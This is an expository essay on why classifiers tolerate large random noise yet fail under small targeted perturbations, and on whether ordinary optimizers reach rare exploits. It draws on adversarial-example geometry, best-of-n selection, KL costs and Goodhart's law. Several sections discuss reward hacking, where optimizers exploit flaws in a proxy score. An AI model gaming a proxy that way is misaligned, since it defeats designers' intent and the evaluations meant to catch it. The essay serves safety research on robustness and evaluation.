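# Robustness to random noise and to worst-case perturbation: does the gap show that exploits need targeted search?

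## The gap and the inference drawn from it

Robustness is the degree to which a system keeps working correctly when something disturbs it. One common way to measure it is to add random disturbances and note how large they must grow before the system fails. Another is to search for the smallest disturbance, of any shape, that makes it fail. On many systems the two results differ greatly. Neural networks, fluid flows, power grids and memory chips often tolerate large random disturbances but fail under much smaller ones of the right shape. Some people find this reassuring because they infer that dangerous inputs are so rare that only a search meant to cause failure will find them. Others think that any capable optimizer will find them while pursuing something else.

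In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained small neural networks to tell pairs of things apart, such as cats and aeroplanes, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs. They then attacked each picture using the network's gradient, which measures how much the network's error would change if each pixel got slightly lighter or darker. Shifting all the pixels together in the direction that raises the error fastest adds a faint pattern to the picture. A pattern of this kind flipped the label on about 90 percent of the test pictures, though an altered cat still looks like a cat to a person.

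For every picture on which the attack had worked, Sutton and colleagues drew 2,000 samples of random static at each of several strengths, and counted the static as successful if even one sample changed the label. Static up to twice the size of the faint pattern succeeded on 0.17 percent of the pictures. At five times the size the figure was 2.6 percent, and at ten times it was 41 percent. These figures are medians over several pairs of classes. Larger networks, trained on the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection, were even more resistant to static. The attack succeeded against one of them, ResNet50, on 94 percent of pictures, but static ten times as large succeeded on only 2.5 percent of those.

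### The terms

The *failure set* is all the inputs, states or actions on which a system, or a model of it, goes wrong. For the network above, this set includes every picture of a cat that the network labels "aeroplane". The definition includes models because many optimizers work on a simulation or a learned score, in which case the errors that count are those in the simulation or score.

Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) define the idea precisely for images in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*. They measure the total volume of points within a fixed radius of a picture where the network's label changes but a human's label would stay the same. Without the condition on the human's label, the failure set would also include pictures that really had turned into something else.

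The *measure* of a set is the probability that a draw from a stated distribution lands in it, so it depends on the distribution as well as the set's volume. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the networks and their failure sets stayed the same, but random noise ten times the size of the attack caused failures on two pictures in five, while noise twice the size of the attack caused almost none.

Much of the technical literature uses the complement of this quantity, called "probabilistic robustness". *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the probability that a prediction stays correct when the disturbance is drawn from a given distribution, so the measure of the failure set is one minus that probability. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) describes it more plainly as the proportion of harmless disturbances in an endless run of random ones.

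*Noise robustness* is the size at which a random disturbance causes failure with a stated probability. *Worst-case robustness* is the size of the smallest disturbance of any shape that causes failure. For images, "size" usually means the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes. The *gap* is the difference between the two kinds of robustness, usually quoted as a ratio. In *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard show a photograph of a cauliflower that a network can mistake for an artichoke. Random noise has to be roughly 400 times larger than the worst-case pattern to cause the mistake, which fits their result that the ratio grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. The ratio also depends on the chosen probability of failure, because noise robustness does.

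### Three ways to arrive at a failure

A *random disturbance* is a draw from a distribution that does not depend on where the failures lie. Sensor noise and gusts of wind fit this definition, or come close enough for testing. The chance that one draw causes a failure is the measure of the failure set under that distribution.

*Targeted search* has the failure itself as its objective, as in the gradient attack on the cat pictures. That attack can be quick even when only a tiny fraction of perturbations cause the failure, because the gradient gives a direction to move in, so the search doesn't have to find the right pattern by chance.

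*Ordinary optimization* is a search for high scores on some task, with no aim of causing failure. A program that adjusts the shape of a wing to reduce drag does this, and so does a learning algorithm that improves at a game. Such a search is not random, since it keeps or discards candidates according to their scores, but it is not an attack either. The disagreement is over whether, near a failure set, it mostly misses the set, as static does, or heads into it, as the gradient attack does.

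### Mere failures and exploits

Whether a failure pays makes a difference here. A *mere failure* is one that raises no score. The cat that the network labels an aeroplane is a mere failure, because in the experiment no task rewarded anything for the word "aeroplane". (The attack did have an objective of its own, but that objective was the failure.)

An *exploit* is a member of the failure set that also raises the score an optimizer is maximizing. The essay *Goodhart's Curse* describes how IBM once paid its programmers per line of code. The number of lines served as a *proxy*, a measurable score that an optimizer maximizes in place of what its designers want. A program padded to several times its necessary length is bad work, but it earns the programmer more money. The programmer need not mean the company any harm. Reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score in a way its designers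 did not intend, has the same structure.

The same input can be a failure in one setting and an exploit in another. Suppose a picture-generating program earned a point each time the network answered "aeroplane". The cat picture with the faint pattern would now earn a point, although neither the picture nor the network had changed. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, applies this to AI systems that rely on a flawed helper, such as a second network that supplies the training signal. Exploitation is more likely where training rewards the main system for what the helper outputs, and less likely where the main system's goal has little to do with the helper, as when the helper is a tool that only inspects the system's internals.

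This makes it hard to reason from the gap, because the dispute is about exploits and researchers usually measure the gap on mere failures. Sutton and Fawzi and their colleagues counted changed labels, and no label was worth anything to anyone. A measured ratio of 400 doesn't show how many of the failures would raise a given score, or whether a search that tries to increase that score would come near them.

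### The inference in four steps

The reassuring argument runs as follows.

1. The gap shows that the failure set has small measure.
2. Chance does not land in a set of small measure.
3. Only a search aimed at failure reaches it.
4. Optimizers with other goals do not aim at failure, so they do not reach it.

Stalder and colleagues nearly state the first half outright. They reason that if adversarial attacks were frequent, a few samples of random noise would be enough to find one. Since finding one in practice takes elaborate deep-learning optimizers, they conclude that the attacks must make up a small subset of all possible disturbances. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) likewise traces adversarial examples to "regions of small volume", and objects that training against the worst case overcompensates for rare events. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) apply a similar priority in *Probabilistic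 Adversarial Training*, where their training method gives an adversarial example less weight the more extreme the error it causes. All of this work concerns classifiers under disturbance, and it does not by itself commit anyone to a view about optimizers with other goals.

The first two steps also need care with numbers. If 2,000 samples of static all leave a label unchanged, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the failure set's measure is below roughly 0.15 percent. Establishing a smaller figure requires more samples, a better estimator or a theory of the failure set's shape. If the measure is p and there are N independent draws, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at one in a million, a thousand draws give a 0.1 percent chance of a failure and three million give a 95 percent chance. "Chance does not land there" therefore means "not in as many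 draws as the system will ever face", which may be true of a bridge but not of a memory chip.

The third step leaves out ordinary optimization, which is neither random nor hostile. Even if random draws miss a set, a search of this kind may find it. The argument therefore needs a claim about such searches, which the fourth step is meant to supply.

Some people in debates about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers want, defend that step. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial*, an essay that goes on to dispute the point, reports that many alignment thinkers doubt the need for a security mindset. Their central argument is that nothing in the alignment of a superhuman learning system supplies adversarial optimization. In an online discussion, *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust*, one participant argues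 more specifically that holes in an agent's value function (the part that rates outcomes) are no reason to think the agent will steer towards them. The participant's reason is that an agent can direct its optimization in many ways, most of them unrelated to those holes.

### The rival view

The opposing claim is that a capable optimizer reaches sets of small measure whenever doing so improves its objective. *Optimization Amplifies*, an essay on why AI alignment might need mathematical precision, illustrates this with random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single draw has a less than one in ten thousand chance of exceeding 4, but the largest of a large enough batch almost certainly exceeds it. The essay explicitly applies the point to any optimization, adversarial or otherwise.

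*Goodhart's Curse* describes the mechanism for proxies. Let V stand for what people value and U for the score meant to track it. An optimizer that just seeks very large values of U tends to land where U overestimates V, because overestimates are over-represented among the highest scores. The essay calls this "neutrally optimizing" and compares the optimizer to a genie that finds the loopholes in a wish without being evil. It also says that nobody has yet convincingly spelled out the exact conditions under which this happens. If the score and the true value rise together in the right way, picking the highest score is still the best way to get a high value.

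In the same online discussion, another participant makes the dispute concrete with a reinforcement-learning agent, one that learns from rewards. One network predicts the consequences of actions, a second proposes actions and a third rates the outcomes. A planning procedure tries many sequences of actions and takes the one with the best rating. If a few strange plans get enormous ratings by mistake, the planner will find them through its ordinary search. The objector replies that a sensible agent builds on kinds of plan that have worked before instead of rating every conceivable plan, so it has no particular reason to try the strange ones.

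Both participants could accept every measurement of the gap. They could also agree that random noise rarely causes failures, that attackers often find them, and that an optimizer has no special tendency to produce failures that bring it no reward. They disagree about whether the agent's search includes the plans that are rewarded by mistake. That depends on how the agent searches and how widely, neither of which can be inferred from the size of the gap.

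### What it decides in practice

Random testing takes little compute, and for many purposes it is the right test. Zhao argues that worst-case evaluation is often unnecessary for systems in benign environments, which only need to keep the probability of failure below an acceptable threshold. Zhao treats worst-case robustness as a matter of security, where someone may be attacking the system, and probabilistic robustness as a matter of safety.

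An optimizer with an innocent goal fits badly into that division. The environment looks benign because no one intends harm, but the optimizer selects inputs for their scores, so they are no longer draws from the distribution the testers used. If the four-step inference holds, testers may treat such a system like any other in benign surroundings, and the failure rate under noise is a fair guide to what will happen. If the rival view holds, testers can learn very little about exploits from that rate and would need a search comparable in strength to the optimizer the system will face.

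It is already fairly clear that robustness to random noise does not protect a classifier from deliberate attackers. Sutton and colleagues describe classifiers that are "probabilistically stable" but "deterministically unstable": random noise almost never causes them to misclassify, yet an attacker can compute a small disturbance that does. Random testing cannot find this weakness efficiently. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, training with even large random disturbances did little to reduce vulnerability to attack and lowered accuracy considerably. In the PRBench comparison of 229 trained models, Zhang and colleagues found that training against worst-case disturbances generally improved resistance to random ones as well, but training against random disturbances did not produce worst-case robustness.

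## What geometry says about the size of the failure set

The first step of the reassuring argument is to infer from a wide gap that the failure set has small measure. We can test this inference on a classifier with a flat boundary between right and wrong answers, because we can calculate both the gap and the failure set exactly. The gap is wide, but the failure set is half of the input space.

### Why noise misses a nearby boundary

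Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, use a toy task to show where the gap comes from. Every picture contains one line, and the classifier must tell whether it is vertical or horizontal. The vertical pictures are also very slightly brighter all over. A classifier that compares the total brightness of the pixels with a threshold therefore gets every picture right, even though it ignores the direction of the line.

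Suppose the pictures measure 50 by 50 pixels, and a picture of a vertical line exceeds the brightness threshold by an average of 0.002 per pixel, on a scale where the line has a brightness of about 1. Darkening every pixel by slightly more than 0.002 then changes the answer. Random noise darkens some pixels and brightens others, so its effects on the total mostly cancel. To change the answer just 1 percent of the time, the noise needs a standard deviation of about 0.043 per pixel, over twenty times the uniform darkening. Yet the pictures that this classifier labels "horizontal" aren't rare, since they include every picture whose total brightness falls below the threshold, whatever it shows.

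The same reasoning works for any flat boundary. Let r be the distance from a picture to the boundary. This is the distance to the nearest failure, so it measures worst-case robustness. Now add independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation s to each of the picture's d coordinates. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, since moving parallel to the boundary doesn't change the picture's distance from it. That part is a single normal draw with standard deviation s, whichever way the boundary faces. So the probability of failure is Φ(−r/s), where Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below t.

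The number of dimensions, d, doesn't appear in that formula, but it affects the length of the noise. The squared length is a sum of d squares that average s² each, so a typical noise vector has length s√d. Almost all of this length is parallel to the boundary and has no effect. For a failure rate of 1 percent, r/s must be 2.33, so the gap is √d/2.33.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) works through an example with the dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 coordinates. If noise with a standard deviation of s = 0.1 in each coordinate causes an error 1 percent of the time, the nearest error lies 0.23 from the original picture. The noisy pictures lie about 5.54 from it, more than twenty times as far.

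We can keep this boundary where it is and change only the noise:

| Noise per coordinate (s) | Typical length of the noise | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.018 | 1 | about 10^−37 |
| 0.05 | 2.8 | about 2 in a million |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 1 percent |
| 1 | 55 | 41 percent |

The failure set is half of space in every row of the table, and only the probability that the noise lands in it changes. A tester using noise of length 1 might still reasonably conclude that failures are extremely rare, because nobody could run enough random tests to see one, even though the noise goes more than four times as far as the nearest failure. Moving the centre of the noise has an even bigger effect than changing its size. If we moved the centre 0.23 towards the boundary, half of the draws would fail, even with the weak noise in the top row.

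The first step of the argument therefore has very little content. If a system withstands large random noise, its failure set has small measure *under that noise* by definition. Learning that the nearest failure is close does not strengthen this conclusion. The set may still have large measure under another distribution, such as that of the inputs an optimizer produces.

A classifier can have a wide gap without having a defect. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, made 100 by 100 pixel images with random static in the left half and solid black or solid white in the right. A linear classifier trained on them learned to ignore the static and use the right half. To fool it, an attacker has to push the right half past grey, at which point a person would change the label too, so the classifier is sound by any ordinary standard.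 But because its boundary is flat and the images have 10,000 dimensions, the formula above gives a gap of 100/2.33, or about 43, at a 1 percent failure rate.

### Giving a random search a little freedom

Fawzi and colleagues proved in 2015 that the gap for linear classifiers grows as √d. At a failure rate of 1 percent, the gap is between about 0.31√d and 1.07√d by their theorem. They also measured the gap on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, by training classifiers to separate 4s from 5s. For a linear classifier, the average worst-case distance was 0.08 and the noise robustness was 0.97, a ratio of 12. The flat-boundary formula gives the same ratio, 28/2.33. Two classifiers with curved boundaries had ratios of about 11 and 10.

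In 2016 Fawzi and colleagues studied disturbances between pure noise and a full attack. They chose m directions at random in the d-dimensional input space and looked for the smallest harmful disturbance that combines only those directions. With m = 1 this is random noise, except that its strength and sign are chosen, and with m = d it is an unrestricted attack. The smallest harmful disturbance is about √(d/m) times the worst-case distance. This is because projecting any fixed direction onto a random m-dimensional subspace keeps, on average, a fraction m/d of its squared length, and this applies to the direction that leads straight to the boundary.

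Searching even a small part of the space therefore removes most of the gap. If the search is restricted to 1 percent of the dimensions, chosen at random, the ratio for the cauliflower photograph falls from roughly 400 to about 10.

Fawzi and colleagues restricted their search for a perturbation to combinations of shifted and scaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", which left about one of every 228 dimensions. The best combination made a network label a picture "pineapple", though the altered picture looked the same as the original.

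The search inside the random slice is still targeted, because it looks for the smallest change that alters the label, so the result does not imply that every optimizer working in a restricted space will hit failures. It does rule out the reassuring idea that an attacker needs access to a few very special directions. Whether a search with a different goal moves towards the boundary depends on how that goal lines up with the direction to the boundary.

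The result for networks with curved boundaries assumes that the curvature is small enough. At each point on the boundary between two classes, and for each side, consider the largest ball that touches the boundary there while staying entirely on that side. R is the smallest radius of all these balls, and the curvature is 1/R. The theorem requires R to be at least roughly 5d/m times the distance from the picture to the boundary. If m is 1 percent of d, R must be at least about 500 times that distance, and the requirement is far stricter for a single random direction. The requirement applies only to boundaries between the picture's own class and nearby classes, not to the sharp corners where several classes meet.

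Curvature is hard to measure in thousands of dimensions, so the paper tested the prediction directly. It used four networks, two of them trained on ImageNet, and varied m from the full number of dimensions down to a hundredth of it. The average size of the harmful disturbance was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted value. Two-dimensional cross-sections of the boundaries also looked nearly straight, except near the corners.

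### Scattered pockets or one region

The idea that failures are intrinsically rare goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the term "adversarial examples". Szegedy and colleagues found that disturbances averaging about 0.06 per pixel could reduce a network's accuracy on MNIST digits to zero. Random noise of size 1 per pixel made the digits hardly readable, but networks still classified about half of them correctly. They described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around a picture would not find efficiently.

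They compared these pockets to the rational numbers, which can be written as fractions. A number drawn at random from the real line is almost surely irrational, yet every number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. Tanay and Griffin turn this into a classifier that labels an irrational number by its sign and gives a rational number the opposite label. This classifier would pass every random test, but an attacker could still fool it with a change as small as you like. Its failure set has measure zero, so the first step of the inference would be correct here.

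Szegedy and colleagues offered this only as a possible explanation and said they did not deeply understand how often such failures occur. Tanay and Griffin object that it gives no reason why training would produce such a bizarre rule. They propose a simpler picture, in which a flat boundary runs close to the data. In thousands of dimensions, random disturbances hardly ever point directly enough at the boundary to cross it, although they often would in a low-dimensional drawing.

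The two accounts imply different things about the errors that noise causes. If failures are scattered pockets, an error found by noise should usually lie in a different pocket from one found by an attack. Ford and colleagues tested this by drawing flat slices through the space of pictures, each passing through an original picture, an error found with random noise and an error found with a gradient attack. In the slices they chose to illustrate the flat model, both errors lay in the same connected region, and the region's edge was nearly straight.

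One of these slices ran through a photograph of a panda. At a typical distance of 31, the classifier labeled about 0.1 percent of noisy copies "miniature poodle". From that rate, the flat model predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. The agreement is good for such a simple model, though an attack that allowed any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

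Another experiment on a single CIFAR-10 picture is, I think, more telling.

Ford and colleagues added noise with s = 0.05, which caused errors about 1.7 percent of the time, and averaged many of the misclassified pictures. The average was still misclassified, although it was only 0.33 from the original picture, while each noisy picture was about 2.8 away. The errors therefore shared a direction. If their directions had been unrelated, the disturbances would have cancelled and left something very close to the original, with its correct label. The nearest error that the attack found was at a distance of 0.12, close to the 0.11 that the flat model predicts.

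Other slices are less tidy. In one that passes through two noise errors, the boundary doesn't appear to come near the original picture. In another, the attack error and the noise error have different labels, and the regions have a more complicated shape. Two errors that are connected within a flat slice are also connected in the full space, but two that look separate may still be connected by a path outside the slice.

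Real classifiers can have pockets too. Fawzi and colleagues left support vector machines with a radial kernel out of the noise measurements in their 2015 experiments. These classifiers often assigned one class to "small pockets" and the rest of the space to the other class. For a picture in the large region, random noise of any strength might never reach the chosen failure rate. Such a classifier has a failure set that is small in the sense the argument requires, at least for pictures in that region. The gap alone doesn't distinguish it from a classifier with a flat boundary, so one has to examine the classifier itself.

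Recent work suggests that failure sets extend along nearly every dimension of the input space. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from images of pure static and adjusted each one until a network assigned it to a given class with over 90 percent confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, these images varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of a class varied along only about 20. Across 18 networks, those whose confidently classified images varied along fewer dimensions tended to be more robust to attack.

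A high-dimensional set can still have a small volume. A tiny ball in 3,072-dimensional space, for example, has all 3,072 dimensions. The starting images were also spread over every dimension, and a short climb from each would preserve most of that spread. The experiment is therefore better evidence that failures can be reached from almost anywhere than that they fill most of the space.

### Failure sets of any shape

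The calculations so far assume that boundaries are flat or nearly flat, but the *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality* applies to boundaries of any shape. In the classical isoperimetric inequality, a circle has the shortest perimeter of all shapes with a given area. The Gaussian version replaces area with probability under normally distributed noise. Among all sets with a given probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least probability when the set is enlarged to include every point within a distance ε.

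If a failure set has measure μ under noise with standard deviation s, then the points within ε of it have measure at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/s). Setting this bound equal to one half shows that at least half of all noisy pictures lie within −sΦ⁻¹(μ) of a failure. With s = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 percent, that distance is again 0.23. The result holds for failure sets of any shape, but it applies to the noisy pictures and doesn't guarantee that the clean picture at the centre is close to a failure.

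The inequality also provides a test of the pockets conjecture. Among sets of the same measure, a half-space lies farthest from the noisy pictures. If the same measure were scattered in small pieces, most noisy pictures would be much closer to a failure. Ford and colleagues took 1,000 noisy copies of each test picture, attacked every copy and recorded the median distance to an error. For all five networks, the distances were close to the maximum that the inequality allows. The set of errors reached by noise therefore resembles a half-space much more than a scattering of pockets. There could still be additional pockets with negligible measure, which neither the noise nor a gradient attack would detect.

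They also tested the flat model on the clean pictures, by comparing the noise level that causes a 1 percent error rate with the distance to the nearest error they could find. Most results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet lay close to the predicted line, both for networks with ordinary training and for networks trained on noisy pictures. A CIFAR-10 network trained against attacks deviated most, with errors further away than predicted. The measured distances are upper estimates, because a better attack might find a closer error.

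An MNIST network trained against attacks was a more serious exception to the pattern. It resisted small worst-case changes, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise with s = 0.3 was 78 percent, compared with 97 percent for an ordinary network. Earlier work had found that this network reduces the effect of small changes by applying a threshold to the pixels, which makes its boundary far from flat. So the link between the two kinds of robustness holds empirically for many image classifiers, but a designer can build one for which it fails.

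### Are real pictures spread out enough?

The isoperimetric inequality is one of a family of results called *concentration of measure*. In high dimensions, almost all of the probability in certain distributions lies close to any set that isn't too small. For example, *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses a bound that applies to a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions. It implies that if a set covers half of the sphere's surface, all but about one part in seven million of the surface lies within 0.1 of that set.

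They apply this to classifiers. Suppose a classifier assigns at most half of the sphere to the class "cat". Other classes then cover at least half, so nearly every point on the sphere is either labelled something else or close to a point that is. If cats are spread evenly over the sphere, nearly every cat is either misclassified or has an adversarial example nearby. This holds for any boundary shape and any method of training.

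The weak point is the assumption about how cats are distributed. If they are concentrated in a small part of the sphere, they may all lie in the exceptional one part in seven million. The theorem allows for this by multiplying the exceptional fraction by V, the ratio of the class's highest density to the density of an even spread. Once V passes seven million, the theorem guarantees nothing at distance 0.1. Real photographs are far from evenly spread, since their neighbouring pixels tend to match, while most arrangements of pixels are static. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that real image classes are more concentrated than such theorems typically assume. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, concludes that the expansion of small error sets probably doesn't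 explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

Shafahi and colleagues enlarge MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a two-by-two block of identical pixels, which quadruples the number of dimensions but leaves the picture the same. They prove that the best achievable worst-case robustness doubles, as does the length of the picture, so the larger digits are no more fragile in principle. For a linear classifier carried over to the larger digits, however, the flat-boundary formula implies that the gap doubles. The gap widens because independent noise partly averages out within each block and so has less effect for its length, while the failures are no rarer than before.

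In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tried to measure how much of the fragility of real networks concentration can explain. They searched for sets of pictures with few other pictures nearby, which would make good failure sets for a defender. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against attacks misclassified 12.7 percent of ordinary test pictures, and 53 percent when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. The best set they found covered 14.2 percent of the pictures, and only 29 percent after they added every picture within the same reach. The gap was much smaller on MNIST, where the network's error under attack was 10.7 percent and the enlarged set covered 8.3 percent.

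Concentration therefore can't account for the whole weakness of the CIFAR-10 network. The search found a set of pictures but no method of learning it, so it doesn't show that anyone could train a classifier with the better failure set. It does show that, on real data, a failure set can contain a substantial share of pictures while few others lie close to it. When Mahloujifar and colleagues measured changes by their overall length, they found a set that contained 5.14 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures and grew to 5.83 percent after they added every picture within a distance of 0.49. A classifier with that failure set would get about one ordinary picture in twenty wrong, and an attacker limited to that distance could raise the error rate only slightly.

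## What selection for a high score does to rare failures

Steps 3 and 4 of the reassuring argument concern optimizers. An optimizer considers many options and acts on one that scores well, rather than on a typical one. Its chance of failing is therefore the share of high-scoring options that fail, which can be thousands of times larger or smaller than the share that fail under random noise.

### Exploits among the high scorers

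Suppose an optimizer chooses among options drawn from a *base distribution*, which is what the search would produce before any selection for high scores. One option in a million is an exploit, and every exploit scores 8. The scores of the other options follow a standard normal distribution, so practically none of them reaches 8. The optimizer discards every option below some threshold:

| Options kept | Ordinary options that pass | Exploits among those kept |
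|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.0001% |
| Score above 3 | 0.13% | 0.07% |
| Score above 4 | 0.003% | 3% |
| Score above 5 | 0.00003% | 78% |

The number of exploits is the same in every row, but their share rises because the threshold removes ordinary options and keeps the exploits.

*Best-of-n selection*, which draws n options and keeps the highest scorer, has the same effect. An exploit is selected whenever one is drawn, so by the earlier formula for independent draws, the chance of selecting one is 0.1 percent with 1,000 draws and 63 percent with a million. Choosing at random from the million options would give an exploit only one time in a million. The selection rule doesn't refer to failure, so step 3 is false in this case.

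If the rare failures in this example instead score the same as ordinary options, their share stays at one in a million, whatever the threshold and however many draws the optimizer makes. If they score one point lower on average, with the same spread, their share among options above 4 drops to about one in 110 million. If they score one point higher, it rises to about one in 23,000. In each case, selection multiplies the odds of a failure by the fraction of failures that pass the threshold divided by the fraction of ordinary options that do. Step 4 is therefore right about failures that don't raise the score, but it can be badly wrong about exploits, which do.

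Selection can favor an exploit whose reward is only slightly higher than that of a good output. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. The first has an acceptability of 0.9 and a reward of 0.62, and the second has an acceptability of 0.6 and a reward of 0.48. Each appears 49 percent of the time. The third appears 2 percent of the time and has an acceptability of only 0.4, but its reward is 0.64. Reward and acceptability correlate at about 0.88 across the base distribution, which would look excellent in a test. Choosing the highest-reward output from four draws raises the average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.84, but with 19 or more draws the average is lower than for a single random draw.

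Selection can raise the probability of a rare set by only a limited factor, at most 1/q when keeping the top fraction q of options and at most n for best-of-n. Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents as a safer alternative to a maximizer, uses this limit by picking at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the best option. With q at 1 percent, the exploits in the first example would come up one time in 10,000, however high they scored.

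The same ceiling limits what a small test can reveal. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that best-of-N selection depends almost entirely on roughly the top 1/N of scores. With 64 draws, nearly half the winners come from the top 1 percent. They prove that if two scoring rules differ only in the true quality of their top-scoring fraction δ of options, the average true quality of the winners differs by at most Nδ times the full quality range. A defect in the top millionth is almost undetectable with 1,000 draws but may dominate the results with a million.

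### What selection costs

Researchers often measure an optimizer's strength by the KL divergence between its output distribution and the base distribution. To compute it, they take the logarithm of the factor by which each option's probability has changed, then average over the optimized distribution. For best-of-n selection, the divergence equals ln n − (n−1)/n nats when scores never tie.

The derivation replaces each score with its quantile u, the fraction of base options that score lower. A base option is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1. For the winner of n draws to be at u, one draw must land there and the other n−1 must fall below it, so the winner's density is n·u^(n−1). The average logarithm of that density over winners is ln n plus (n−1) times the average of ln u. The average of ln u is −1/n, so the result is ln n − (n−1)/n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment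 policy* (2024) proves that this formula is an upper bound in general, including for language models, whose possible answers are discrete.

Choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 samples produces a KL divergence of 5.9 nats from the base distribution, and choosing the best of a million produces 12.8. Moving all of the probability onto a set with base probability p requires a divergence of at least ln(1/p), which is 13.8 nats for a set of one in a million and 20.7 for one in a billion. Making exploits a thousand times rarer therefore raises this minimum by only 6.9 nats. An optimizer that samples blindly still needs a thousand times as many draws, so rarity does protect against that kind of search.

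Other optimizers can produce exploits more often than best-of-n selection at the same KL divergence. A common objective in training language models is the expected score minus β times the KL divergence. The optimum multiplies the probability of each option by e^(score/β) and rescales. In the million-to-one example with β = 0.5, exploits make up 55 percent of the optimal distribution, at a divergence of 7.8 nats. Best-of-n selection with the same divergence uses about 6,400 draws and finds an exploit 0.6 percent of the time. The results differ because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, while the exponential rule gives a score of 8 a weight of about nine million. This is the theoretical optimum, though, and a training process that never samples an exploit cannot reinforce one.

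### Searching in a direction

Many optimizers start from one option and keep changing it in whatever direction raises the score, so they can find an exploit without one turning up in a sample. Whether such a search reaches a failure depends on the angle between its path and the shortest path to the boundary.

Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance r, and c is the cosine of the angle between the search's direction and the shortest path to the boundary. Each unit of travel brings the search c units closer, so if c is positive it crosses after a distance of r/c. An attack follows the shortest path, so it has c = 1 and crosses after a distance of r. A search at right angles to that path has c = 0 and never crosses, and one with a negative c moves away from the boundary.

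A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528 coordinates. The cosine between a random direction and the attack is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its typical size is 1/√d, or about 1/388. Half of all random directions therefore never reach the boundary, and a typical one of the rest reaches it after about 388r. A task direction with c = 0.1 reaches it after only 10r, although it points 84 degrees away from the attack.

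The brightness classifier from the line-drawing task shows how easily a cosine of 0.1 can arise. Its pictures have 2,500 pixels, and uniform darkening changes the label at a distance of about r = 0.1. Suppose a program dims 25 of the pixels to save ink, an objective unrelated to the label. The cosine between this change and uniform darkening is √(25/2,500) = 0.1, and the label flips once each of the 25 pixels is about 0.2 darker. The total change then has length 1, or 10r.

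Suppose the score is a flawed proxy, U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error, and an option fails when X exceeds some limit. The shortest path to failure is then the direction in which X rises fastest. A search that climbs U also tends to climb X, because X is part of U. If V and X rise fastest in perpendicular directions and the slope of X is a tenth of the slope of V, the cosine c is again about 0.1. For a failure that isn't an error in the score, c could be as small as for a random direction, unless the task and the failure happen to involve the same features.

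The risk depends on how strongly the task and the failure are aligned, and on how far the search travels. A program that generates pictures from scratch may easily travel a distance of 10r, while one that only retouches them may be unable to. Measuring the gap gives a value for r, but not for c or the distance travelled. Real boundaries also curve, and real searches change direction, so r/c is at best a guide to the first crossing.

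### When a high score is mostly error

Proxies usually track true value fairly well over ordinary options. *Goodhart's Curse* left open the question of when pursuing a proxy stops helping, and *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* took it up. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) then proved a series of theorems about it in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, which also writes the proxy as U = V + X. Two of the theorems give the average V among options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold t, as t grows.

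The effect of selection depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds x eventually falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*, as a normally distributed error is.

Suppose first that the error X is heavy-tailed and independent of V, and that V has a sufficiently lighter tail. (The theorem requires a condition on X slightly stronger than a heavy tail.) As the threshold rises, the average V among the selected options approaches the average without selection. For example, suppose the probability of an error above x falls as 1/x³ and the threshold is 100. An option with V = 0 needs an error of at least 100 to pass, and an option with V = 5 needs at least 95, which is only 17 percent more likely. At a threshold of 1,000, the advantage of V = 5 shrinks to 1.5 percent. A very high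 score is therefore good evidence of a large error but almost no evidence about V.

A light tail reverses this. A standard normal error is about 110 times as likely to exceed 4 as to exceed 5, so an option with V = 1 is about 110 times as likely to pass a threshold of 5 as one with V = 0. That factor grows with the threshold, so if V has no upper limit and is independent of the error, its average among the selected options grows without limit. (The exact condition is that the probability of the error exceeding x + 1, divided by the probability of it exceeding x, goes to zero as x grows.) When V and X are both normal with equal spreads, V accounts for half of a high score on average.

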